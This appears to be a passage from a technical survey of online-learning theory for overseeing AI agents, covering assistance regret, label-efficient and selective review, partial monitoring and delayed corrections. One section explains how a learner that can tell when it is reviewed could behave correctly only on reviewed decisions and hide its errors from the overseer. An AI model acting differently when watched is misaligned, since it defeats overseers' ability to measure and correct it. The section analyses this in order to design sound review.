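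The agent can solve this by exploring on the human's behalf. It tries every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise follows the human's most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret then goes to zero if the human suggests the option with the highest average reward to date more often than any other.

A human who learns well alone is not necessarily easier to help. Suppose a human suggests the same option again after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone, they keep returning to poor options, and their regret grows in proportion to T. But if rewards are either 0 or 1, the agent can tell from each suggestion whether its last choice succeeded. It can then run the best available bandit algorithm on these inferred rewards without following the suggestions.

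In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a trained agent reduced this human's regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. An agent trained on the right model of the human increased the human's total reward by 3.75, while one trained to expect a human who already knew the best option reduced it by 1.97. All the humans in these tests were simple programs, so the results don't show which model would suit real people.

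Communication also limits what any assistant can achieve. If each of 1,024 options is equally likely to be the best, an assistant that chooses wrongly at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits of information from the human, which takes at least eight yes-or-no signals.

### When the human responds to the agent's plan

An agent can learn more if it controls the circumstances in which the human acts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a setting in which the agent announces a policy at the start of each episode, and the human, who knows the reward function, chooses the best policy to go with it. The agent sees the human's full policy but not the reward.

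In one test problem, a human and an agent move a cart through a 7 × 7 grid with locked doors between the cells. The agent can unlock two doors at a time, and the human steers the cart towards three rewards whose locations only the human knows. Each agent policy creates a different maze, and the human's route through it reveals something about where the rewards are.

If the agent could create any environment, a single response could reveal the whole reward function, up to a scale and a constant that don't affect behaviour. But the design of that environment depends on the reward function, so the agent can use such an environment to check a guess in one episode but still has to find the right guess.

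Their practical algorithm keeps every reward function that is consistent with the human's responses so far, picks one of them, and announces the best policy for it. Its average regret goes to zero with probability 1, under two main conditions:

- The human always responds optimally and breaks ties at random.
- Whenever a wrong reward function leads to a poor joint plan, at least one of the human's optimal responses contradicts that reward function.

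The second condition rules out cases in which the agent never discovers its error. For example, the agent might keep a door locked because it wrongly believes nothing is behind it. If the human then takes the route the agent predicted, the agent has no reason to revise this belief.

The proof gives no rate, and Kleine Büning and colleagues leave regret bounds as an open question. Any general rate would have to allow for very hard cases. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, study a similar game in which the second player knows the reward and always responds optimally. The number of rounds the first player needs ranges from constant to exponential, depending on the structure of the reward.

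In the maze, the agent's regret per episode soon fell well below that of a method that used observations of the human in only one maze, though this was an average over just five runs. Planning becomes harder if the human responds imperfectly, because the agent may have no policy that is best from every starting situation.

### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a regret bound for repeated assistance games. In each round:

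1. The human sees their current preference and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees this action, but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees how large it was.

The preference may change every round, but the sequence can't depend on what the players do. For the running example, suppose there are 100,000 rounds, 20 possible preferences, and ten actions for each player.

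*Assistance regret* compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The human's policy gives an action for each preference, and the assistant's gives a response to each human action. There are 10^20 × 10^10 = 10^30 such pairs.

The algorithms' regret is measured against only a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward. If the best pair would earn 90,000, the benchmark is 56,891. A team that earned 56,891 would have zero regret by this measure, despite falling 33,109 short of the best pair.

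### Why the benchmark is only 63%

The reduced benchmark comes from a limit on computation. Suppose the human's action serves only as a signal, and each response by the assistant suits some preferences and earns nothing for the others. With ten human actions, the assistant's policy can contain at most ten different responses. Finding the best policy then means choosing ten responses that together suit as many preferences as possible. This is a maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best coverage.

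Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to learning. Suppose an efficient algorithm had regret of order T^(1−ε) for some ε > 0 against a larger fraction, with constants polynomial in the size of the game. Running it on random preferences would solve Feige's problem quickly, which would imply RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve if they may sometimes answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", but never the reverse. Most computer scientists believe RP is smaller than NP.

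With unlimited computing power, a single planner who controlled both players and saw each preference afterwards could do much better. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human's best action for each preference is easy to compute, so the planner could run Hedge on the 10^10 assistant policies. Its regret against the full benchmark would be at most √(50,000 × ln 10^10), or about 1,073, but it would have to store ten billion weights.

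The efficient algorithm avoids this by first allowing the assistant's policy to be a mixture of responses, which makes the optimization easy. It then randomly rounds the mixture to a single policy. Suppose that for each of the ten human actions, a tenth of the mixture is on a response that suits the current preference. In the easier problem, this counts as full coverage. But if the algorithm rounds each action independently, the chance that no suitable response remains is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With more actions and proportionally smaller shares, this chance approaches 1/e, which accounts for the lost 37%.

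### Dividing the regret between the players

The two players also have to coordinate without a central planner. In the solution of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human runs the planning algorithm for both players and carries out the human half of each plan. The assistant can't see the plan and has to learn its own half from the human's actions and the rewards. Against the reduced benchmark, their assistance regret is at most the sum of

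- the regret of the joint plans,
- the assistant's tracking regret, measured against a sequence of policies that changes as often as the plan does,
- δT, where δ is the probability that the plan changes more often than expected.

The human should therefore change plans rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly. The assistant can use any algorithm with the best possible rate of tracking regret. One option is to run a separate copy of fixed share for each human action, modified to work when the assistant sees only the reward of the response it chose.

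Ignoring logarithms, the planning algorithm has regret of order √T and changes its plan about √T times. Tracking regret grows as the square root of the product of T and the number of changes, so here it is of order √(T·√T) = T^(3/4), which is also the rate of the whole method.

The bound also grows with the number of actions. If the human has M_H actions and the assistant has M_A, the main term is of order M_H^(5/4)·M_A^(3/4)·T^(3/4). With ten actions each and 100,000 rounds, this is about 560,000 even without constants and logarithms. That is more than all the reward available, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale.

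Most of the delay occurs because the assistant has to discover each new plan by trial and error. If the players can agree on a code in advance, the human can announce the change. They choose a random string of human actions as an alarm signal, and a code that assigns a sequence of human actions to every assistant policy. In the example, the alarm takes ten actions and the new policy another ten, so each change causes a delay of at most 20 rounds. The chance that the alarm ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 100,000.

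This reduces the rate to √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because a game in which the human has only one action is an ordinary online learning problem for the assistant. Whether the players can reach this rate without a code is an open question. In the example, the bound is still about 63,000 before constants and logarithms, which is roughly the benchmark's maximum possible value.

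### Preferences that react to the players

These guarantees fail if the preferences can depend on earlier play. Suppose there are 11 preferences and ten human actions, and the assistant earns 1 if it names the current preference. In any round, there is at least one preference that the assistant has at most an even chance of naming correctly. To do better on a given preference, it must name that preference with probability above 1/2 after some human action. Each action can meet this condition for only one preference, so ten actions cover at most ten of the 11.

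An adversary who knows both algorithms can find this preference and choose it every time, so the players earn at most 50,000 in expectation. The best fixed pair in hindsight can ignore the rarest preference and earn at least 90,909. The reduced benchmark, 63% of that, is still 57,465, so regret against it also grows in proportion to T. The proof relies on the two players randomizing separately, with no shared information hidden from the adversary.

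A real person's preferences may well change in response to what an assistant has done, though rarely in such a hostile way. The result shows that no guarantee can cover every such change, but milder changes may still be manageable.

### The human's half of the algorithm

The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. In the example, they would have to maintain a probability distribution over mixtures described by 100 numbers, sample from it and round the result to a plan. For the faster rate, they would also have to interrupt their work with 20-action codes. This is feasible for a program acting on a person's behalf, but hardly for a person.

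When the human is an ordinary person, only the assistant's half of the guarantee holds. Its bound on tracking regret doesn't depend on how the person chooses actions, so the assistant still competes with the best sequence of responses to what the person actually did, among sequences that change a limited number of times. But if the person never takes an action from which the assistant would have learned something important, the assistant's regret doesn't include the resulting loss.

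## When the human reviews only some decisions

Halving and Hedge learn from the overseer's answer to each of the 100,000 requests, and few organisations would pay for that much checking. Helmbold and Panizza asked how many errors a learner must make if it gets only some of the answers (*Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, 1997). Researchers call this problem *label-efficient prediction* (a label is the right answer for one decision).

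### Random review

The simplest scheme picks decisions for review at random:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. A coin flip, independent of everything so far, selects the decision for review with probability k/T.
3. After a review, the learner updates on the overseer's answer. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose an algorithm's regret over T decisions is at most R(T) with full feedback. With random review, its expected regret is at most

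(T/k)·R(k).

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, analysed a single algorithm of this kind. Plaut and colleagues extended the argument to any full-feedback algorithm, provided that each extra decision adds no more to R than the one before. The comparator is the policy with the lowest expected loss. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

- The learner changes only after reviews. On the reviewed decisions alone, it therefore behaves exactly like the full-feedback algorithm on a shorter sequence. If there are K reviews, its regret on them is at most R(K).
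- The coin flip is independent of the learner's action and of the right answer. Expected regret on the reviewed decisions is therefore k/T times expected regret on all decisions.
- Expected regret on all decisions is then at most T/k times the average of R(K). K is k on average, and because R never speeds up, the average of R(K) is at most R(k).

In the running example, suppose the overseer reviews 5% of requests, so k = 5,000. Each of Halving's errors then has a 1 in 20 chance of review, so it makes up to 20 errors on average for each one it learns from. It needs to learn from at most 10 errors, so its bound rises from 10 errors to an average of 200. Hedge's regret over the 5,000 reviewed decisions is at most 132. Scaling this to all requests raises its bound from 589 to about 2,630.

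Nobody ever sees most of these errors. If Halving makes 200, the overseer can expect to see 10 of them and miss 190. The same happens at every rate of review:

| Share reviewed | Halving: bound on errors | Errors the overseer sees | Hedge: bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 589 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 1,316 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 2,633 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 5,887 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 18,616 |

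Ten recorded errors can mean a total of ten or ten thousand, depending on what share of requests the overseer reviews. The overseer would have to review half of all requests to bring the expected number of unseen errors down to ten.

These figures are also averages over the coin flips. In a single run with 5% of decisions reviewed, Halving's total stays below about 370 with 99% probability. For Hedge, a general single-run bound in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* comes to about 40,700 at the same confidence. That bound is so large mostly because the proof uses loose constants.

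### The cost of missing answers

In the agnostic case, no other way of choosing 5,000 decisions can do much better than random review against an unrestricted adversary. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, for any learner limited to k answers, some sequence causes regret of at least c·T·√(ln(N − 1)/k), where c is a constant. The regret of Hedge with random review is at most T·√(ln N/(2k)), which is of the same order.

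A simple case shows where this rate comes from. Suppose one rule is right with probability 1/2 + ε on every decision and the others are right with probability 1/2. Finding the good rule among N rules takes on the order of (ln N)/ε² answers. If ε is about √((ln N)/k), k answers are too few, and the learner loses about ε on each of the T decisions.

In *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning*, Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues prove that, for infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension d, the best achievable regret is of order T·√(d/k), up to logarithmic factors.

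To keep regret on the order of √T, the overseer must therefore review a constant share of all decisions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that average regret can still go to zero with far fewer reviews, slightly more than log T, but the convergence can be very slow. With 100 reviews in the running example, Hedge's bound is still nearly a fifth of all decisions.

### The review must not affect the action

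The proof requires the learner to be *query-agnostic*, meaning its action does not depend on whether the overseer is reviewing that decision. Otherwise, the reviewed decisions are not a fair sample of its behaviour.

A learner that can tell when it is being reviewed could do what the overseer wants on the 5,000 reviewed decisions and the opposite on the other 95,000. The overseer would find no errors, so multiplying by 20 to estimate the total would also give zero. An agent that suspects it is being tested could fail the condition in this way.

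The same problem can arise without any such intent. If an agent sees the overseer's answer before acting and follows it, every reviewed decision will be correct, even if the agent would have chosen wrongly on its own. A simple safeguard is to record the agent's choice before the coin flip.

The requests must not depend on upcoming reviews either. If an operator checks every twentieth request, anyone who knows the schedule can put the difficult requests between reviews. Devulapalli and colleagues show that choosing one random request from each block of 20 can also fail. Their adversary sends requests on which two rules agree until the block's review has taken place, then switches to a request on which they disagree. The overseer never reviews that request, so the learner can only guess. On average, 9.5 requests in each block come after the review. Over 5,000 blocks, a learner that guesses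 wrong half the time makes 23,750 errors, while one of the two rules makes none.

Independent coin flips avoid this because a past review gives no information about the next one. Block sampling still works if the whole sequence of requests is fixed in advance, and the bound is again (T/k)·R(k).

### When the answer comes before the action

The human's answer helps more if it arrives before the agent acts. The agent then makes no errors on reviewed decisions, while the comparator still may, and this offsets some of the regret from the other decisions. Advance answers can also prevent catastrophes, but they can greatly reduce regret even when every error is minor.

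*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves a regret bound of order (T²/k²)·ln N for this setting, provided k is at least about √(T ln T). In the running example, Hedge with a suitable learning rate has regret of at most about 1,340 if the human reviews 5% of decisions, roughly half the earlier figure. If the human reviews 20%, regret is at most about 75, compared with 1,316 when the answers come after the action.

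### Choosing what to review

Random review uses much of the overseer's time on requests whose answer is already clear. In the realizable case, where some rule in the class is perfect, the learner can request review only when the rules consistent with past answers disagree, as a KWIK learner does. This takes at most 1,023 reviews. If the learner takes the action most of these rules recommend before each answer arrives, it makes at most ten errors, and the overseer sees all of them. In this case, the 1,023 chosen reviews are much better than 5,000 random ones.

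The advantage is less secure when the overseer can answer fewer questions than there are rules. Helmbold and Panizza consider learners that follow the majority of N rules and ask at most k questions on average, where k is at most N/3. An adversary can force any such learner to make at least 2T/(9k) unseen errors over T requests. For k = 300, the adversary uses 900 rules and gives each a stretch of about 111 requests on which that rule alone disagrees with the rest. It picks one of the 900 at random to be the true rule. The learner has at most a one-third chance of asking a question during the true rule's stretch. If it doesn't ask, it follows the majority and is wrong all 111 times, so it makes at least 74 unseen errors on average. The upper bound for random review here is 3,323, so there may be room for improvement, but no choice of questions can eliminate the errors.

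A learner can also ask less often when the surviving rules disagree only slightly. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) gives a formula for this. If the minority makes up a fraction r of the surviving rules, the learner asks with probability 1/log₂(1/r). It always asks when the rules split evenly, and it asks one time in ten when a single rule out of 1,024 disagrees with the rest.

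The expected number of errors is still at most 10, even though some questions are skipped. If the minority is right, an answer reduces the list to a share r of its size, which is equivalent to log₂(1/r) halvings. Multiplying this by the probability of asking gives one halving per error on average, the same as with full feedback.

When no rule is perfect, Castro and colleagues use Hedge and ask with probability at most 4A(1 − A) + η/3, where A is the share of the weight behind one of the two actions. The agent asks every time when the weight is evenly split, about 37% of the time when 90% is on one side, and about 5% of the time when 99% is on one side. After a question it was unlikely to ask, the agent makes a larger update to compensate for the questions it skipped. The bound on regret stays at 589.

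How many answers this saves depends on the sequence. If one rule's expected loss is lower than every other rule's by at least Δ on each decision, the learner needs about √T/Δ² answers, ignoring logarithms, or about 1,300 for Δ = 0.5. But if risk scores are spread evenly over the 1,024 thresholds, neighbouring rules differ on only about one request in a thousand, so Δ is at most about 0.001 and the bound exceeds the total number of decisions. In simulations of a threshold problem, the method needed far fewer answers than full feedback requires, so the bound may overstate the number needed.

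### Margin and eluder dimension

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that chooses its questions when the overseer's answers are noisy. The learner has a class of models that each give the probability of every answer in every situation, and one of them is correct.

Two quantities determine how many questions the learner needs to ask. The first is the *margin* of a situation, which is the probability of the overseer's most likely answer minus that of the next most likely. The margin is 0.8 if the overseer would say "refer" 90% of the time and "carry out" 10%, and 0.1 if the split is 55 to 45.

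The *eluder dimension* of a class is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each new one could still reveal a difference between the true model and some other model that has matched it in all the earlier ones. For the 1,024 thresholds it is 1,023, far above the Littlestone dimension of 10. It is this high because the sequence of scores that forces a KWIK learner to ask 1,023 questions rules out only one threshold at a time.

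Their algorithm, SAGE, keeps track of all models that fit the past answers reasonably well. It asks when one of them might favour a different action from its current choice. Let T_ε be the number of decisions with a margin of at most ε, and E the eluder dimension. For a finite class of N models, ignoring constants and logarithms of T, SAGE guarantees

- regret of at most εT_ε + (ln N)/ε,
- at most T_ε + E·(ln N)/ε² questions.

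Both hold for any ε. A situation with a small margin may need many questions, but choosing the less likely answer there costs little.

Suppose the overseer in the running example follows one of the thresholds but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. The margin is then 0.8 everywhere. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is about 9 and the bound on questions is about 11,000. If the margin is only 0.25, the bound on questions exceeds 100,000, so it no longer guarantees fewer questions than reviewing every decision.

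Sekhari and colleagues prove that a learner cannot achieve such low regret without some dependence of this kind, even when every margin is large. Their lower bound uses the *star number*, which is closely related to the eluder dimension. This result requires an adversary who controls the situations. If the situations instead come at random from a fixed source, a smaller quantity called the *disagreement coefficient* can replace the eluder dimension. For thresholds it is about 2, which reduces the bound on questions from about 11,000 to about 22, again ignoring constants.

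The method also extends to long episodes. On Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, it performed as well as methods that query at every step, with far fewer queries.

### When only one action gives feedback

Sometimes the agent's action determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long called this *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it.

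In a variant of the running example, the agent declines requests instead of referring them. If the agent carries out a request, the overseer sees the result and can judge the decision. If it declines, nobody learns whether the request was acceptable. An agent that declines everything will therefore have no recorded mistakes, however many acceptable requests it turns away.

If one of the 1,024 rules is perfect, the agent can carry out every request that at least one surviving rule would carry out. Each error then removes a rule, so the agent makes at most 1,023 errors, all of them visible. With a million rules, the bound would be 999,999 errors, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful.

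Alternatively, the agent can follow the majority but, with probability q, carry out a request that the majority would decline. These experiments cause at most qT errors on average. Each good request that the majority rejects has a chance q of being tried, and a successful trial halves the list, so the agent makes at most (log₂ N)/q other errors on average. The best q gives a total of at most 2√(T log₂ N), which is 2,000 for 1,024 rules and about 2,800 for a million.

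In the realizable case with one-sided feedback, the best possible number of errors for a policy class is bounded by a constant, of order √T, or of order T. With full feedback, only the constant and linear cases exist. The √T case includes an infinite class in which each rule accepts exactly one kind of request. A single error identifies the rule under full feedback, but under one-sided feedback the agent has to keep trying new kinds of request in case one is good, and the method above allows about 630 errors in 100,000 decisions.

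Randomizing matters more here than with full feedback. If the class has N ≥ T rules and the best one makes B mistakes over T decisions, the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner is of order √(T(B + ln N)). For T = N = 100,000 and B = 1,000, that is around 10,000 mistakes, ten times as many as the best rule makes.

### What the feedback can reveal

*Partial monitoring* is a general framework that covers all these kinds of feedback. It describes a decision with two tables. One gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the other gives the signal the learner sees. The learner sees the loss only if the signal reveals it.

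*Prediction Learning and Games* describes a gap in the possible rates, based on work by Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer. If any algorithm can bring average regret to zero, then some algorithm has total regret of order T^(2/3) or better. Otherwise, regret grows in proportion to T. Gábor Bartók, Dean Foster and colleagues completed the classification in 2014. For a finite number of actions and outcomes, the two tables fix the best possible regret at one of four rates, up to logarithmic factors:

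| What the tables allow | Regret | For T = 100,000, without constants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action is always at least as good as the others | 0 | 0 | Declining is never worse |
| Actions that compete for best also show which is better | √T | 316 | Apple tasting |
| Only some other, costly action shows which is better | T^(2/3) | 2,154 | Paying for a review |
| No action shows which is better | T | 100,000 | One signal for two different faults |

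The T^(2/3) rate comes from balancing the number of questions against the errors caused by missing feedback. Suppose each question adds as much to the total loss as an error. With k questions, the total loss in the running example is at most k + T√(ln N/(2k)). This bound is smallest at about 2,050 questions, where it is about 6,160.

If a question always adds less than half the loss of an error, asking every time may be the best fixed action when the right answers are hard to predict. Regret then falls to order √T, because asking can itself be the best of the three actions and also shows which one is best. But this regret may be measured against an agent that asks every time.

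In the linear case, more data does not help. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives an example with three outcomes that each call for a different action, but two of the outcomes always produce the same signal. An overseer creates this problem by saying only "wrong" about two faults with opposite remedies. The learner can do about as well as the average of the two remedies, but it can't find out which is better.

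The classification applies to repeated decisions of one kind. It doesn't directly give the rate for a class of policies that respond to different situations.

### Paying for questions

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that must learn about both its environment and a human's preferences. The agent has several options, each of which produces "yes" with an unknown probability φ and "no" otherwise. For each option, the human's preference for "yes" over "no" is an unknown number θ between 0 and 1. The reward is θ after "yes" and 1 − θ after "no", but the agent sees only the outcome.

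At each step, the agent can either try an option or ask the human about one. The human answers "yes" with probability θ, and the question has a reward of −1. Regret is measured against always choosing the option with the highest expected reward. Several common methods have regret that grows in proportion to T:

- *Asking at regular intervals.* Each question costs at least 1 compared with the best option. One question every 20 steps therefore adds at least 5,000 to regret over 100,000 steps.
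- *Exploring first and then stopping.* However long the exploration lasts, there is some chance that the agent settles on the wrong option and never corrects this.
- *Thompson sampling.* This method chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. A question always has a reward of −1 and is never the best action, so the agent never asks. It learns nothing about the human, and its expected reward stays at 1/2 per step.

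Jeon and Van Roy compare the second method to the usual practice of collecting human feedback before a model's release and then relying on it. They propose *information-directed sampling* instead, which at each step minimizes the squared expected loss from an action divided by the information the agent expects to gain from it. The agent therefore asks for feedback when the answer would be informative enough to justify the expected loss from asking, and asks less as its uncertainty falls.

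The regret of this method is at most √(33 ln(4T))·(AT)^(3/4), where A counts both options and questions. With 16 options and 16 questions, the bound for 100,000 steps is about 1.6 million, although regret cannot exceed 200,000. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about a billion steps.

The method did much better in simulations with 16 options, where its regret, averaged over ten random problems, grew roughly as √T. Agents that first tried every option 100 or 500 times incurred high regret while exploring and still sometimes missed the best one, so their regret kept growing linearly.

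Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate for information-directed sampling here is √T. This would not contradict the T^(2/3) rate for costly questions, because that rate applies to the worst case, while their regret is an average over randomly drawn problems.

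## When corrections arrive late

Even an overseer who reviews every decision correctly needs time, and the agent usually keeps making decisions in the meantime. The *delay* D of a correction is the number of decisions the agent makes after the corrected one and before it has learned from the correction. In the basic protocol, D = 0 because each answer arrives before the next request.

### Copies that take turns

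Any learner built for immediate corrections can handle a fixed delay of D requests if the designers run D + 1 copies of it in turn. With D = 500, there are 501 copies. The first handles requests 1, 502, 1,003 and so on, and the second handles requests 2, 503, 1,004 and so on. By a copy's next turn, the correction of its last decision has arrived. Each copy therefore learns as if there were no delay, but on only about 200 of the 100,000 requests.

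Adding up the copies gives two bounds:

- If one copy makes at most M mistakes, all of them together make at most (D + 1)M. Halving's 10 mistakes become up to 5,010.
- If the original regret bound is R(T), the new one is (D + 1)·R(T/(D + 1)). The best rule for the whole sequence cannot beat the best rule for any copy's share of it, so the sum of the copies' regrets is never less than the total regret. When R grows as √T, the bound grows by a factor of √(D + 1). Hedge's 589 becomes about 13,200.

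The copies are wasteful, since each learns from only one correction in 501. Halving can get the same guarantee with a single list. We can pick out the agent's first error, then the first error at least 501 decisions later, and so on. The correction for each of these errors arrives before the next one occurs, so each halves the list, and there can be at most ten. Every other error falls within 500 decisions after one of these, so the total is again at most 5,010.

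### An hour can be a long delay

Because D counts decisions, it depends on the agent's speed as much as on the reviewer's. Here the reviewer always takes one hour:

| Pace of the agent | D | Bound on mistakes | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request a minute | 60 | 610 | 4,600 |
| 500 requests an hour | 500 | 5,010 | 13,200 |
| One request a second | 3,600 | 36,010 | 35,300 |
| Ten requests a second | 36,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

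In the last row, the agent finishes all 100,000 decisions in under three hours, and both bounds exceed the number of decisions. A thousand slow instances that share one learner have the same effect as one fast agent. Retraining time also counts towards the delay.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Weinberger and Ordentlich proved in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002) that taking turns in this way achieves the smallest possible worst-case regret, provided each copy is optimal. The difficult sequences are those that change only once every D + 1 decisions.

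For the 1,024 thresholds, an adversary can send 501 requests with the same score before the agent receives any correction on them. The adversary then rules that whichever answer the agent gave less often was correct, so the agent has made at least 251 errors. Repeating this at each of the ten levels of the mistake tree forces any deterministic learner to make at least 2,510 errors, half the upper bound. *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* (Mesterharm, 2005) gives upper bounds and some restricted lower bounds of this kind.

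For regret, the adversary can reuse the earlier coin-flip construction but flip one coin for each block of 501 identical requests, so that every flip counts 501 times. This forces an expected regret of about 7,900, so the best achievable expected regret lies between that and 13,200.

Delay does much less harm when there is no adversary. Joulani, György and Szepesvári found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it when outcomes come independently from a fixed random source. With such a source, it doesn't matter which decision a correction belongs to, so the learner can store corrections and use them in any order. Suppose all requests look alike, and one action is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A delay of 500 requests then adds at most 0.2 × 500 = 100 expected errors.

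### When delays vary

To handle variable delays, Joulani and colleagues create a new copy only when every existing one is waiting for a correction. The number of copies is then one more than the largest *backlog*, the number of earlier decisions still awaiting correction. If delays are random and independent with an average of 500, the expected number of copies is below 677, and Hedge's bound is about 15,300. This holds even if a few corrections take extremely long to arrive.

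*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) uses a single learner that updates whenever a correction arrives. The paper splits the learner's regret into the regret it would have without delay and a term for *drift*, which is how far the learner's choices move between a decision and its correction.

A version of this argument works for Hedge. One correction changes the agent's chance of error on any request by at most η/4, where η is the learning rate. The number of corrections missing at each decision is the backlog, and the backlogs add up to the total delay, D_tot. Regret is therefore at most

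(ln N)/η + ηT/8 + ηD_tot/4,

and the best η brings this to √((T + 2D_tot)(ln N)/2).

With a fixed delay of 500, D_tot is about 50 million and the bound is 18,600, somewhat worse than the bound for the copies, but the agent needs only one set of weights. The best learning rate falls from 0.024 to about 0.0007. A learner with a long delay has to make a small update for each correction because hundreds more about the same fault may already be on their way.

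These settings require knowing the total delay, D_tot, in advance. Ryabchenko and colleagues achieve regret of order √T + √D_tot without that knowledge. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives a single learner that also adapts to the shape of the loss function.

Sometimes it is best to ignore a late correction. Suppose 99,000 corrections are immediate and 1,000 arrive 20,000 decisions late. The formula gives a bound of about 11,800. If Hedge ignores the late ones, they add at most one error each, and the total bound is about 1,590. Ryabchenko and colleagues include a skipping rule that does as well as the best choice of corrections to ignore, up to a constant factor.

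Late and sparse feedback also combine better than one might expect. If the overseer reviews each decision with probability q, under the same conditions as for random review without delay, Hedge's bound becomes

√((T/q + 2DT)(ln N)/2).

With a delay of 500, reviewing only 5% of decisions instead of all of them raises the worst-case bound by about 1%, from 18,600 to 18,800.

The overseer may also judge only the action the agent took, without saying which action would have been right. For K actions, *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Erez and colleagues, 2025) proves an optimal bound of order √(KT ln N) + √(D_tot ln N), in which the limited feedback enlarges only the first term. With ten actions and a delay of 500, the terms are about 2,600 and 18,600, ignoring constant factors.

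### Queues that never clear

If the agent handles 500 requests an hour and the reviewers only 400, the delay grows for as long as the agent runs. After 100,000 decisions, 20,000 are waiting for review. The total delay is about a billion, and Hedge's bound is 83,000. The reviewers would do better to skip a random quarter of the requests and keep up with the rest. If they then answer within an hour, the bound is again about 18,600.

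Delays that grow in proportion to the time elapsed can keep average regret from going to zero. Suppose requests come in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and one coin flip per block decides the right answer for every request in it. Corrections arrive only when the block ends, so no learner can do better than guess, and over 100,000 requests it makes 50,000 errors on average. But the last block contains half of the requests, and either "always carry out" or "always refer" is right for all of them. In expectation, the better of these two policies makes about 25,000 fewer errors than the learner, and this gap grows in proportion to the number of requests. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) makes the general point that even optimal predictors can fail to have vanishing average regret.

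*No Weighted-Regret Learning* (2021) shows that two standard algorithms still meet a weaker guarantee when the delay of decision t grows as fast as t log t. Their *weighted* regret, which counts later decisions for less, still vanishes. With weights of 1/t, for instance, every block in the example above counts about equally, so a lucky last block matters less and luck averages out over many blocks. But this guarantees little about the agent's most recent behaviour.

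### Corrections that never come

If each correction has an independent 20% chance of getting lost, the result is the same as randomly reviewing 80% of decisions, and Hedge's bound rises only from 589 to 658. The effect is much worse if the missing corrections have something in common. If an overseer never answers questions about scores from 300 to 699, the agent can't tell rule 300 from rule 700 and may be wrong on every request in that range.

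The absence of a complaint can also be informative. Suppose 10% of an agent's decisions are wrong, and customers complain about 80% of the wrong ones and none of the others. Once the time for complaints has passed, a decision that drew no complaint has a 2.2% chance of being wrong. Before then, the agent can't tell whether the decision was right or a complaint is still on its way.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) introduces a measure of how much late and missing answers raise the number of examples a learner needs when situations are drawn at random. The lower bound on that number applies to every learner, and the upper bound matches it on the hardest cases in the proof. However, the upper bound holds only for an idealized "oracle" learner, so it doesn't yet guarantee anything for a system one could build.

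### When the action determines the delay

A lender knows the result of refusing a loan immediately, but a granted loan may take years to default. Joulani and colleagues give a bound for random outcomes that accounts for such differences in delay. The delay for each action adds to the expected loss at most the action's largest backlog of results yet to arrive, multiplied by how much worse the action is than the best one. If carrying out requests is worse than referring them by 0.2 per decision and its results take 10,000 decisions to appear, the delay can add up to 2,000 to the expected loss. The delay in those results adds nothing if carrying out requests is the better action.

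When the method needs feedback on an action and has none stored, it repeats that action until some arrives. This is a concern for a deployed agent, which may take the same untested action 10,000 times.

Their guarantee for the copies holds against an adversary only if the delays do not depend on the agent's actions. The drift bound for Hedge holds even when they do, but the total delay then also depends on the agent's choices. To state the bound in advance, the designers need a limit on how long any action can take to show its result.

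### One verdict for several decisions

An overseer may review a batch of decisions together. If they judge each one separately, this is a case of variable delay and the copies still work, although *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) notes that the copies' result then depends on the order within the batch. Learning is harder when the overseer gives only a single verdict on whether the whole batch was right.

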